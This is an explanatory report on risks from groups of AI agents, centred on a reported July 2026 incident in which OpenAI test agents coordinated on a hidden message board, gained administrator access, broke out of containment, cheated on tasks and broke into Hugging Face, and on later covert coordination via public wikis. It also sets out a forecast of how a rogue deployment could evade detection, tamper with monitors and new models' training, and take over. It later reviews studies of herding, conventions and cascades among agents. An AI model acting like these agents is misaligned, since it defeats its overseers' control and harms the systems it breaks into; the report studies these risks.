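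Even if selection makes swarms more persistent, it need not make them more ambitious. A swarm that has modest aims and uses little computing power may last longest because nobody notices it. The agents of 19 July, a more ambitious group, gained administrator access to the computer cluster they were running on, but they were so conspicuous afterwards that OpenAI quickly shut them down.

### A sudden turn without a hidden goal

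Anderson describes a "sudden turn", in which many agents go wrong at once because of the situation they are in. None of them needs to have had a lasting hidden goal beforehand. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe instead involve a model that secretly pursues the same goal everywhere and waits for its chance.

This could happen by contagion, or as a correlated failure among agents that share an environment. For example, thousands of agents at an AI company might work in the same code repository, and text in it could make every copy of a model that reads it misbehave.

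Suppose a developer tests a model in 10,000 situations and it behaves badly in only one. The developer can reasonably conclude that the model has no stable bad goal. But if 5,000 copies meet that one situation at the same time, all of them may go wrong. They would also share a temporary aim, so they might help one another, which agents making ordinary errors would not do. Anderson therefore argues that developers cannot show their systems to be safe just by showing that individual models lack stable goals.

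Cotra's account of July supports the idea that agents' situation affects how they behave. The investigators found no particular evidence that the agents misbehaved because their tasks involved hacking, and they think it mattered much more that the tasks were impossible. OpenAI also reported that an agent broke out of its containment and cheated on a biology task after the company had failed to provide a working tool. The investigators could not test their explanation by experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

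Similar agents may also fail to act as a check on one another. No agent is known to have reported the July scheme to a human. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, attributes this partly to training that rewarded cooperation and partly to the agents sharing the same underlying model and similar prompts.

Anderson considers a sudden turn less dangerous than a coordinated plot by agents with lasting goals. A temporary aim would normally disappear when the agents' runs ended, unless they left instructions for others to find. Developers could also discover some triggers by testing a single agent, if they thought of the right situation, but they would not learn how a large group would develop after the trigger.

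### Cotra's forecast

Cotra wrote in late August 2026 that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted by Platformer. Cotra also expected that within six months, leading agents would probably be able to set up a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company without the company's knowledge. A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs on a company's computers outside its control.

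Cotra expanded the explanation on 30 August after some readers wondered how a takeover could happen so soon. The six months refer to agents' ability to gain a foothold, and Cotra calls the steps from there to a takeover plausible.

A rogue deployment could begin when agents obtain an employee's access rights and use them to start unmonitored agents. In July, each agent had a fixed budget and could not create more agents at will, but such a deployment might escape that limit. Cotra imagines 100 to 10,000 agents using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice. They could interfere with the systems meant to detect them and invite new models to join, or tamper with those models' training to make them loyal to the group. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research to AI, and governments and armed forces would come to depend on its models. The group might eventually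 control the company and then be able to seize power more widely.

The July agents' behaviour is one reason for doubt. They hardly thought about humans, which Cotra considers one of the most comforting facts about the incident. But the same models can reason well about people in other settings. The agents planned around an automated scorer because they had read that one would check their work, and Cotra thinks they would probably have planned around human reviewers if they had read about those instead.

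OpenAI had also turned off monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The attack is therefore weak evidence of what agents could do in a company that monitored them. Cotra accepts that a dramatic improvement in security could change the six-month forecast. Slower AI progress would give people more time to notice a rogue group, but Cotra doubts that this would ensure they caught it.

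Other writers question whether the July group was very new. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, describes hundreds of separate programs running at once on the same servers, and notes that the model was reportedly tuned to cooperate, which made some communication likely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack as one more accident in a complex system. Both accounts could be right about how the group arose without settling what it could do next. A group that forms by accident can still be an agent by the test that Jørgensen and colleagues propose.

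The weakest step in the forecast is the one from a group that cheats on tests to a group that works to preserve and expand itself. The group's final goal could drift, though the events of July offer little support for this. The group could also start to preserve and expand itself without any change in its final goal, because more computing power and less monitoring would help it cheat. Cotra points out that the July agents already sought general-purpose resources that were useful for many of their projects. A swarm that kept running and recruiting after its members had passed their tests would be a clearer sign of danger.

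## The view that these risks are overstated or easy to contain

Sceptics doubt that AI agents will cause large cascades or form dangerous groups. Some point out that agents still work together badly, or that people are responsible for much of what looks like group behaviour. Others argue that simple precautions are enough, or that the July attack on Hugging Face needed unusual conditions. Some of the best evidence for these arguments comes from researchers who worry about groups of agents.

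### Agents still work together badly

Agents that hardly affect one another are unlikely to develop a shared aim. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou found that agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI, barely adapted to one another despite constant contact. Lee, Bu and colleagues argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) that no population of agents yet amounts to a society. By their definition, a society needs many agents that interact over a long period under shared rules, make their own decisions, and can pursue their own objectives when these conflict with the group's. Neither team concludes that such groups are safe.

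Two experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show how limited teamwork among AI agents can be. In one, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. Agents changed the game by submitting pull requests, which are proposed edits that take effect only after someone merges them into the main version.

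In groups of 80 building games, agents running on two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their work, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models, shared files widely and still merged most of their work. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

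In the other experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. They could talk on a forum and had instructions to review one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21. The group also used 27 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents.

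The group found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core code that the independent agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods did about equally well per token. They mostly found different flaws, with only 12 in common. The agents in the group built their own tools and specialised, and Anthropic expects this kind of teamwork to do better in the long run. Because the group was also free to choose where to look, the experiment doesn't show how much the teamwork itself helped.

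The AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue goals such as raising money for charity, provides evidence over a longer period. It began with four agents, which the organisers judged "moderately successful at collaborative work" in AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*. It now has 27 agents, which run for eight hours a day and share a group chat and documents. Kozobarich (2026), who followed them as an outside observer, reports in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents wrote guides and lists of lessons that later agents didn't read, so they kept relearning the same lessons. They also turned plans for a scavenger hunt into a global logistics platform, and when one agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others tended to stop too.

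Poor teamwork makes a conspiracy less likely, but it can cause accidents. The Village agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits, and offered it to the charity Heifer International. The charity sent back a polite rejection, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded this as evidence that the site was useful, and exaggerated the claim as they repeated it. Eventually they told other organisations that Heifer's staff were using the site to check more than 100 million people. On another occasion, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When humans told them it didn't exist, they decided that the humans were gaslighting them. Kozobarich argues that many such failures arise in the group and that better individual models won't automatically prevent them.

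In July, agents with separate tasks largely organised themselves and worked together, contrary to the claim that agents barely form groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. Of the 533 active on it during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. The group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

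The agents still had trouble working together. One complained that another's programs were blocking its work and that their owner had ignored requests to pause. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects agents to find more ways of communicating and forming groups as they become more capable. Sonnet 5's results in the game test also suggest that sceptics can't rely on poor teamwork to limit these risks for long.

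### People are often behind the agents

Agents that seem to be plotting together may be following people's instructions, or people may have written their messages. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) could not trace any of six viral episodes on Moltbook to a clearly autonomous agent. Tian notes in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) that many studies in which agents fixed prices used instructions researchers had written by hand. After the July attack, Daniel Hulme, the head of an AI safety company, said, "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent" (Live Science, *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*).

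To refute this argument, researchers would need to find agents that cooperate in harmful ways without being instructed to. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing groups of agents, calls this unprompted collusion, which it defines as collusion that appears in the agents' behaviour but not in their instructions.

In Tian's own experiment, language-model agents competed in simulated markets with two sellers, while another model repeatedly rewrote the strategic advice that the sellers shared. The sellers learned to keep prices high without an open agreement, and the advice also worked in markets that had not been used to develop it. No person wrote the strategy, so the experiment shows that collusion doesn't need a human author. But because the sellers shared an adviser, it doesn't show that wholly independent agents would collude. Real competitors don't normally share a strategic adviser, although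 they might if they bought the same pricing software.

Most of the danger would remain even if Hulme's remark about intent were correct. In the accident view, nobody has to intend the harm, and the test for collective agency proposed by Jørgensen and colleagues uses only behaviour. A reader insisted to the journalist Casey Newton that the only intent comes from the prompt. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton replies that companies can be responsible for what their models do without fully controlling them. OpenAI's models broke into another company because training had taught them to achieve objectives, not because anyone had programmed them to break in.

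### Cheap precautions may be enough

Operators can monitor their agents, limit what they can reach, and warn the agents about text containing instructions to pass it on. If such measures reliably stop cascades with little effort or expense, the danger is an ordinary engineering problem. Four accounts once produced about a third of all comments on Moltbook, and Li found that such activity fell from 32.1% to 0.5% of the total after the platform intervened.

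A precaution doesn't have to be very effective to contain an outbreak. Suppose each affected agent would affect two others. A filter that stops 60% of harmful messages lowers this branching number, R, from 2 to 0.8, and an outbreak that starts with one agent then reaches five on average.

Sceptics can also argue that people could have stopped the July attack. OpenAI believes that its chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. The monitors were not running during these tests, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). An article on the security site WeLiveSecurity adds that the attack was not extremely fast, and calls it a human failure to control the agents.

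The strongest evidence against this argument would be a cascade that continued despite good precautions. The monitors were off in July, so that incident does not provide such evidence. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows why an alarm might not have been enough. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and activity on a message board, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know how significant this was. They blocked a known route to greater access and removed exposed passwords and keys, yet by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board.

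The calculation above assumes that the filter has the same chance of stopping every message. If one of these agents finds a wording that gets past the filter and shares it, the filter may stop almost nothing, and R would go back to about 2. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that containment becomes harder to guarantee as models get better at breaking into systems.

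Some problems may need stronger measures. Lee and colleagues cite a simulated market in which agents stopped colluding only when the rules were strictly enforced. Even an easy precaution works only if companies use it when they test their most capable models.

### The worst incident needed unusual conditions

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test with weakened safeguards and many tasks that were probably impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. If the attack depended on these conditions, it is little evidence of how agents would behave in everyday work.

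Newport, a computer scientist, argued in late July that nothing rogue had happened, because systems built for this test are supposed to get around internet restrictions and break into servers. Newport instead blamed OpenAI's sloppiness. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that people had relaxed the controls and underestimated the model. He compared the model to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park because someone left the gate open. Buckley still thought that security professionals should take the models' abilities seriously, and Newport warned that software built to write code is also useful for hacking.

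Both commented before the August reports revealed that over a thousand agents had been working together. The conditions may also not have been so unusual. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that companies had been doing it for years. In his view, the change was in the models' capabilities.

A similar incident outside a hacking test would be strong evidence against the argument, and one came to light in September. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes agents taking a web research test that discovered they could edit public wikis and used them to work together on the answers. Researchers reconstructed about 18,000 posts made over about six weeks on one obscure German programming wiki, according to TechSpot. Volunteers soon found more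 sites, including text-sharing pages and a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher (Fortune, 2026).

So agents don't need a hacking test to form an unauthorised group. Sceptics can still make a narrower version of the argument, because these agents were also cheating on a test and are believed to have come from OpenAI. If unauthorised communication comes from training agents to work in teams, as OpenAI believes, other companies could avoid the problem by training their models differently. However, the Mythos 5 agents that coordinated during the UK AI Security Institute's tests came from Anthropic. The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be an unauthorised group forming among agents that were doing ordinary work for customers with the usual safeguards on.

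### When interaction makes agents more reliable

Agents can also correct one another's mistakes and combine what they know. Whether they do depends on the model and how the group works.

Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from choosing at random. A single agent that knew all the facts was right almost every time, so the problem was in sharing the facts or in trusting whoever shared them.

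In another test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the lies by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%.

Making all agents more trusting or more suspicious would not help. An agent that trusts others less will catch more lies, but it will also ignore a colleague who alone knows an important fact. Human institutions deal with this by making trust depend on the situation. A court, for example, discounts witnesses who have something to gain but can still listen to a lone witness. Anthropic points out that agents have no courts and no reputations to lose.

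Some researchers are trying to build substitutes. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, describes Economy of Minds, a system in which agents bid for the chance to act and earn or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, they develop specialised roles. Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, argues that fixing coordination failures takes better interaction rather than better reasoning. That seems too strong, since more capable models did better in Anthropic's test of sharing facts. But the AI Village shows that giving agents the means to share information is not enough. Its agents can search their entire history but rarely use it well. Kozobarich reports a similar result from TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents could leave written records. The records made knowledge more stable only when later agents read and reworked them.

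The same habits can serve a harmful purpose. In July, OpenAI's agents cooperated to cheat, splitting up the work, offering their expertise in return for help, and building on one another's discoveries.

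## Do AI agents follow the crowd more than people do?

A group of agents is more likely to repeat a mistake if each member relies heavily on what the others have already chosen. Two research teams gave AI agents tasks that earlier researchers had given to people. Agents choosing songs followed the crowd much more than people had, while agents trading a financial asset followed it less.

### The Music Lab

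A hit song may owe its success to its quality or to a lucky start, and it is hard to tell which because we see the song become a hit only once. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this by letting the same songs gain popularity separately in several groups of listeners. Their website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of them from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

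Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands, so their downloads measured each song's own appeal. The rest also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned these visitors to one of eight separate "worlds". Each world's download counts started at zero and included only downloads from that world.

The winning songs varied across the eight worlds, which would not have happened if appeal alone decided success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the others. Hits also took a larger share of the downloads than among visitors who chose independently. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. Salganik and colleagues suggest that this is why experts are so bad at predicting hits.

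Salganik and Watts later showed visitors false counts that reversed the true ranking. They report in *Leading the Herd Astray* that for most songs the false popularity became real, although some of the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

Listing songs in order of popularity shows people which songs are popular and also makes those songs the easiest to find. According to *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021), researchers who separated these two effects found that position on the list added more to unpredictability than the counts did. Another team found no effect of social influence in a supervised laboratory.

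### The Music Lab with AI agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents running on 13 models. For each model they created 17 worlds, with all agents running that model. One was an independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts, and the other 16 were influence worlds of 720 agents each.

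The agents acted one after another. Each saw the titles of 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. An AI music program had written the songs for the experiment, so no model could have learned in training which were popular. To vary the agents' tastes, the researchers gave each an age, gender, country and two favourite genres.

In eight of the influence worlds, agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the songs listed in random order. Hashemi and colleagues call this weak influence. In the other eight, which had strong influence, agents saw the same counts, but the most recommended songs were listed first.

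They used two main measures, both of which start from a song's share of all the recommendations in a world. The first is divergence, which measures how far an influence world departs from independent choice. If a song's share is p in the influence world and q in the independent world, then

divergence = sum over all songs of p × ln(p/q).

It is zero when every song has the same share in both worlds. (The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count, so that q is never zero.)

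The second measure, unpredictability, compares influence worlds with one another. For each song, it takes the gap between its shares in two worlds and averages this over all 28 possible pairs of the eight worlds:

unpredictability = average over songs and pairs of worlds of |p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the song's shares in the two worlds.

Suppose there are two songs, A and B, and independent agents recommend them equally often. In one influence world, A gets 80% of the recommendations. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If A also gets 80% in another world, the divergence there is also 0.19, but unpredictability is zero because the worlds turned out alike. If B gets 80% there instead, the divergence is still 0.19, but unpredictability is 0.6. High divergence therefore means that the counts changed what agents chose, and high unpredictability means that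 chance helped decide the winner.

### How the agents compared with people

Hashemi and colleagues calculated the same measures for the original Music Lab visitors, using downloads in place of recommendations. The models' average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The ratio fell because people reacted more to the ordered list. The list raised the models' divergence by about 65%, which implies that the human figure more than tripled.

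Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less affected. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as people.

The differences in unpredictability were smaller. On average, reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people, and the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Under strong influence, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

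The ninefold figure may overstate how much more the agents followed one another. Even without seeing counts, the agents concentrated on fewer songs than people did, so some songs had very small independent shares. A song that rises from 0.1% to 20% of recommendations adds about 1.06 to the divergence, while a rise from 2% to 20% adds only 0.46. Small independent shares don't inflate unpredictability, because it is calculated without them.

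Early choices mattered a lot. The table below gives correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The "appeal" columns compare songs' shares in the influence worlds with their shares in the independent world. The "first 30" columns compare the choices of the first 30 agents in a world with those of later agents in the same world.

| Population | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, strong influence | First 30, strong influence |
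|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

Under strong influence, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did for all 13 models. Under weak influence, this was true of every model except GPT-5. Among people, it was true only when the songs were listed in order of popularity. In the Gemma 3 4B worlds, the first 30 agents, about 4% of the population, almost entirely determined the ranking for everyone else. But GPT-5's results stayed closer to its independent choices than people's did to theirs, so by this measure not every model followed the crowd more than people did.

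### Do the cascades correct themselves?

A bad start matters less if later choices make up for it. To see whether they did, Hashemi and colleagues split each influence world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half's ranking with the independent ranking. Among people, the correlation rose from 0.63 in the earlier half to 0.77 in the later half under weak influence, and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. It rose in 15 of the 16 human worlds.

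The agents showed no such consistent improvement. Their choices moved towards the independent ranking in some worlds and away from it in others, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A population that stays near its independent ranking from the start has less to correct, which may partly explain this result for models like GPT-5. The worlds also stopped at 720 agents, so correction might have appeared with more.

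More capable models were less influenced by the crowd. Hashemi and colleagues compared the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability. Scores ranged from 1 (Gemma 3 4B) to 48 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). The rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. Newer models are already in use, so agents today may follow the counts less. The researchers expect the trend to continue on simple tasks, but warn that harder tasks, arguments between agents or rewards for agreeing could have the opposite effect.

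Average divergence under strong influence also fell, from 1.19 to 0.75, when agents could read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four. Making the non-reasoning models' answers less random did not reduce divergence.

### How far to trust the comparison

The agents read lyrics, while people heard the music, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. In the weak-influence condition, people also saw the songs in a grid. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human figures as a rough benchmark, and say that only a matched experiment on people could rule out these differences as the cause of the gap between agents and people. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all 13 did the same task with the same songs.

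Every population ran on a single model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mixed group would follow early choices as closely. The task also had no right answer. An agent deciding what to recommend to others could reasonably treat popularity as evidence of what others like, so some of the divergence may reflect sensible use of information.

Another objection is that models may recognise the experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises this against an earlier study, in which researchers told a model how many others had chosen each answer. The wording was so close to that of classic psychology experiments that leading models guessed the study's purpose at once. In the paper's own experiments, where agents discussed the question instead, herding shrank and in some versions disappeared. Hashemi and colleagues' agents responded to real choices by earlier agents, but they too saw explicit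 counts. This matters less for websites and software catalogues, which often display such counts.

### A trading game in which agents herded less

Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested herding in a setting where participants weigh a private clue against the crowd's choices. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a staff paper that does not represent the Fed's views, they repeated a 2009 experiment originally run with 32 finance professionals in London. They replaced the professionals with AI agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

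The players trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. They also see the price and all earlier trades. Before learning which signal they have, they state whether they would buy, sell or not trade under each one. Hansen and Lee count a decision as herding if the player would make the same trade as the majority so far under either signal.

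In one version of the game, the price fully reflects the information in earlier trades, so players do best by following their own signals. In another, the market maker that sets the price doubts there is any news and adjusts the price too slowly. A player who has seen a run of purchases may then do better by buying, even if their own signal is bad.

People herded in about 5% of decisions in the first version and about 6% in the second. The models never herded in either. In the first version, the models bought on good news and sold on bad in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. In the second, they did so in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for people.

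The models were mostly neglecting evidence, although this looks like independent judgement. A revised version of Hansen and Lee (2026) gives an example in which the earlier players had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that the asset was worth 70 on average with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. Those values would be right if nobody had traded yet. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth 96 with a good signal and 83 with a bad one, so buying was the best choice in both cases.

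The models earned less when they ignored the crowd. With the slow-moving price, they averaged 3.8 units of play money per decision. When Hansen and Lee told them at each step whether herding was the best choice, they averaged about 15 and herded in 47% of decisions. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar guidance, so the absence of herding in the basic game is a poor predictor of how they would trade for a bank.

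The labels on the signals also affected decisions. When red meant good news and green meant bad, a quarter of all decisions were outright errors, because Claude 3.5 got all of its own backwards. Llama 3 began to herd in some cases, while Claude 3.7 traded much as before.

Other experiments also find that simulated investors are less excitable than people. Garcia (2026) reports that language-model investors bought about 45% less of a stock after it went viral, whereas people tend to buy more. But *Machine Spirits* (2026) cautions that AI traders may have looked like a calming influence only because the experiments used too narrow a range of agents.

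### Why the results point in opposite directions

The most obvious difference is that the trading game has a price, which rises when many players buy and so discourages others from buying. Nothing similar discourages people from recommending a popular song. But Hansen and Lee also ran a version in which the price stayed at 50, which is close to the 1992 model of information cascades. The models still followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding would have been profitable in about a third of decisions. So the price cannot explain why they did not herd.

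The choice of models doesn't explain it either. Most of the trading models were older than those in the song experiment, and Hashemi and colleagues found that less capable models follow the crowd more.

Part of the difference comes from what the researchers measured. In Hansen and Lee's trading game, an agent counts as herding only if the crowd overrides its own signal. In the song worlds, small influences can add up, because each recommendation raises the count that later agents see. A population could therefore drift far from its independent choices even if no agent herded by Hansen and Lee's measure. The trading sessions also had only eight rounds, which left little time for small effects to build up. Hansen and Lee still found no herding with the slow-moving price when they extended the session to 20 rounds, but that is short compared with a song world, which had 720 agents.

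Attention also matters, because a trader considers one asset, while an agent in the song experiment can read only four of 48 lyrics and may use the counts to choose them. Divergence fell when agents could read 12 lyrics, which supports this explanation, but a large effect remained.

The strength of the agents' own evidence seems the most likely main cause. The trading instructions say the private signal is exactly 70% accurate, which a model can easily use to calculate a value. The crowd's behaviour appears as a list of trades, which is harder to interpret. In the song experiment, only the crowd's preferences are given as a number, not the agent's own taste. The models may rely on whichever evidence is easier to use in a calculation.

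Bini, Cong and colleagues, in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. This offers some support for a difference between choosing songs, which is mostly a matter of preference, and valuing an asset, which is a matter of belief. However, the trading models were not fully rational, since they ignored useful evidence.

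In *AI and Financial Stability*, a discussion of the Fed study, Liu also suggests that the models may have learned not to herd from the finance professionals whom AI companies pay to help train them. Liu then asks what would count as private information for a real trading agent, since almost everything it knows is public. If agents have no private signals to follow, we can learn little from the result about how they would behave in a market.

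Hashemi and colleagues cite tests on 23 models in which measures that made a model better at resisting wrong answers from its peers generally also made it worse at accepting right ones.

### Conventions without a leader

Agents sometimes have good reason to copy one another, such as when they need a common name for something. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Most runs had 24 agents, all running the same model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a larger group.

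Every population settled on a single letter, with no leader and no reward for agreement across the group. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds per agent. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In one test with the letters Q and M, agents on Llama 3.1 chose M 51% of the time in their first round, which is not statistically different from chance, and 56% of the time by the third. The bias appeared only once agents had a history. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the time. More agents then met partners who used M, and the groups came to favour it. Testing agents without any memory would not have revealed this, though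 Baumann and Starnini show that tests in the right social context can predict some group behaviour.

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn established conventions by adding committed agents that always used the other letter. In a similar experiment on people, a committed minority needed to make up about 25% of the group. For AI agents, the figure ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. One committed agent was enough in a group of 48 running on Llama 3, while a group of 24 running on Llama 2 needed 16. The Llama 3 agents remembered only three rounds instead of five, which probably made them easier to sway. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

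An AI population can be much easier or much harder to tip into new behaviour than a human one. Someone might need very few agents to change its habits, but they would have to know which model the agents run on and which habits that model tends to favour.

Critics have objected that the models may have been trained on text about naming games, and that it is trivial for an agent to repeat a word that has just worked. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) replies that this overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points, which it says match results from human experiments. The bias answers the charge of triviality well. The tipping points match less well, since their range of 2% to 67% includes the human figure but doesn't show how close any one model is to it.

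### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would give people and agents the same task on the same screens. For example, each participant could guess which of 48 short texts a panel of readers had liked best, so there would be a right answer. Everyone would get a private hint about the texts. People and each model would each have one independent world and eight influence worlds, as in the Music Lab.

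The researchers would then vary one feature at a time. They could state the hint's accuracy or omit it, show the crowd's choices as totals or as a plain list, and let participants read four texts or all 48. If agents rely on whatever is easiest to calculate with, stating the hint's accuracy should reduce their divergence much more than people's. If limited attention is the cause, most of the divergence should disappear when participants read all 48 texts. Listing the least popular texts first would separate the effect of popularity from that of position, as Hashemi and colleagues suggest. Starting some worlds with false counts would show whether people and agents recover from them equally well.

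Agents are cheap enough for all of this, and mixing several models in a population would add little to the cost. Testing people would be harder, because each version of the task would need 7,200 of them if the worlds were as large as those used by Hashemi and colleagues.

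## Can a population's behaviour be predicted by testing one agent?

Developers mostly test agents one at a time. If these tests can predict how a group will behave, developers could find dangerous cascades before deployment. People who expect accidents could look for the conditions in which a small fault grows large, and people who fear groups with aims of their own could look for early warning signs. Sceptics would have better grounds for calling cascades an ordinary engineering problem. If the predictions fail, the case for fearing groups with their own aims would be stronger, because a group could do things that no test of its members had revealed.

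Tests on one agent have so far predicted simple group choices well, as long as researchers told the agent what the others were doing. There is much less evidence about agents that remember, use tools and write freely to one another.

### When one contact is enough

Rioters in Granovetter's model can see the whole crowd, but an agent on a network sees only its own contacts. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) works out when a single active agent can set off a large part of such a network. Each agent in the model acts once the share of its contacts that are acting reaches the agent's threshold.

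At the start of a cascade, hardly any agent has two active contacts, because the network is large and sparse. The cascade can therefore grow only through agents that act after a single contact does. Watts calls these agents vulnerable. An agent with k contacts is vulnerable if its threshold is no higher than 1/k.

Suppose every agent has a threshold of 25%, meaning it becomes active once at least a quarter of its contacts are active. If each agent has four contacts, one active contact is enough, so every newly active agent activates its three other contacts and the cascade spreads. If each has five contacts, one is only 20%, so the first active agent activates nobody and there is no cascade.

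In most networks, agents have different numbers of contacts. Let q(k) be the share of links that lead to an agent with k contacts, and v(k) the chance that such an agent is vulnerable. The branching number is then

R = sum over k of q(k) × (k − 1) × v(k).

The formula uses k − 1 because one of the agent's contacts set it off. A cascade that starts very small can spread across the network only if R is above 1.

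A network with too few links is too fragmented for a cascade to spread. Adding links connects more agents but reduces the influence of each contact, so too many links also prevent cascades. Watts found that near this upper limit, cascades are rare but enormous. Such a network can absorb many small shocks and then collapse after one that looks no different from the rest. A record without collapses is therefore weak evidence that the network is safe, so measuring how its agents respond would be especially valuable.

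### Mean-field theory

R is the average number of other agents that one active agent activates on its own. Even when R is below 1, a cascade can spread if it starts with more active agents, because some agents then have several active contacts. Mean-field theory accounts for this by modelling each agent as responding to the average state of the agents around it.

Suppose a large population of agents is deciding whether to use a new tool. In every round, each agent looks at three others chosen at random and does what most of them did. If a share x of the population uses the tool, the share in the next round is the chance that at least two of the three use it:

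next share = 3x²(1 − x) + x³.

The tipping point is 50%. A share that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and soon to almost zero, while one that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and 90%, and soon to almost 100%.

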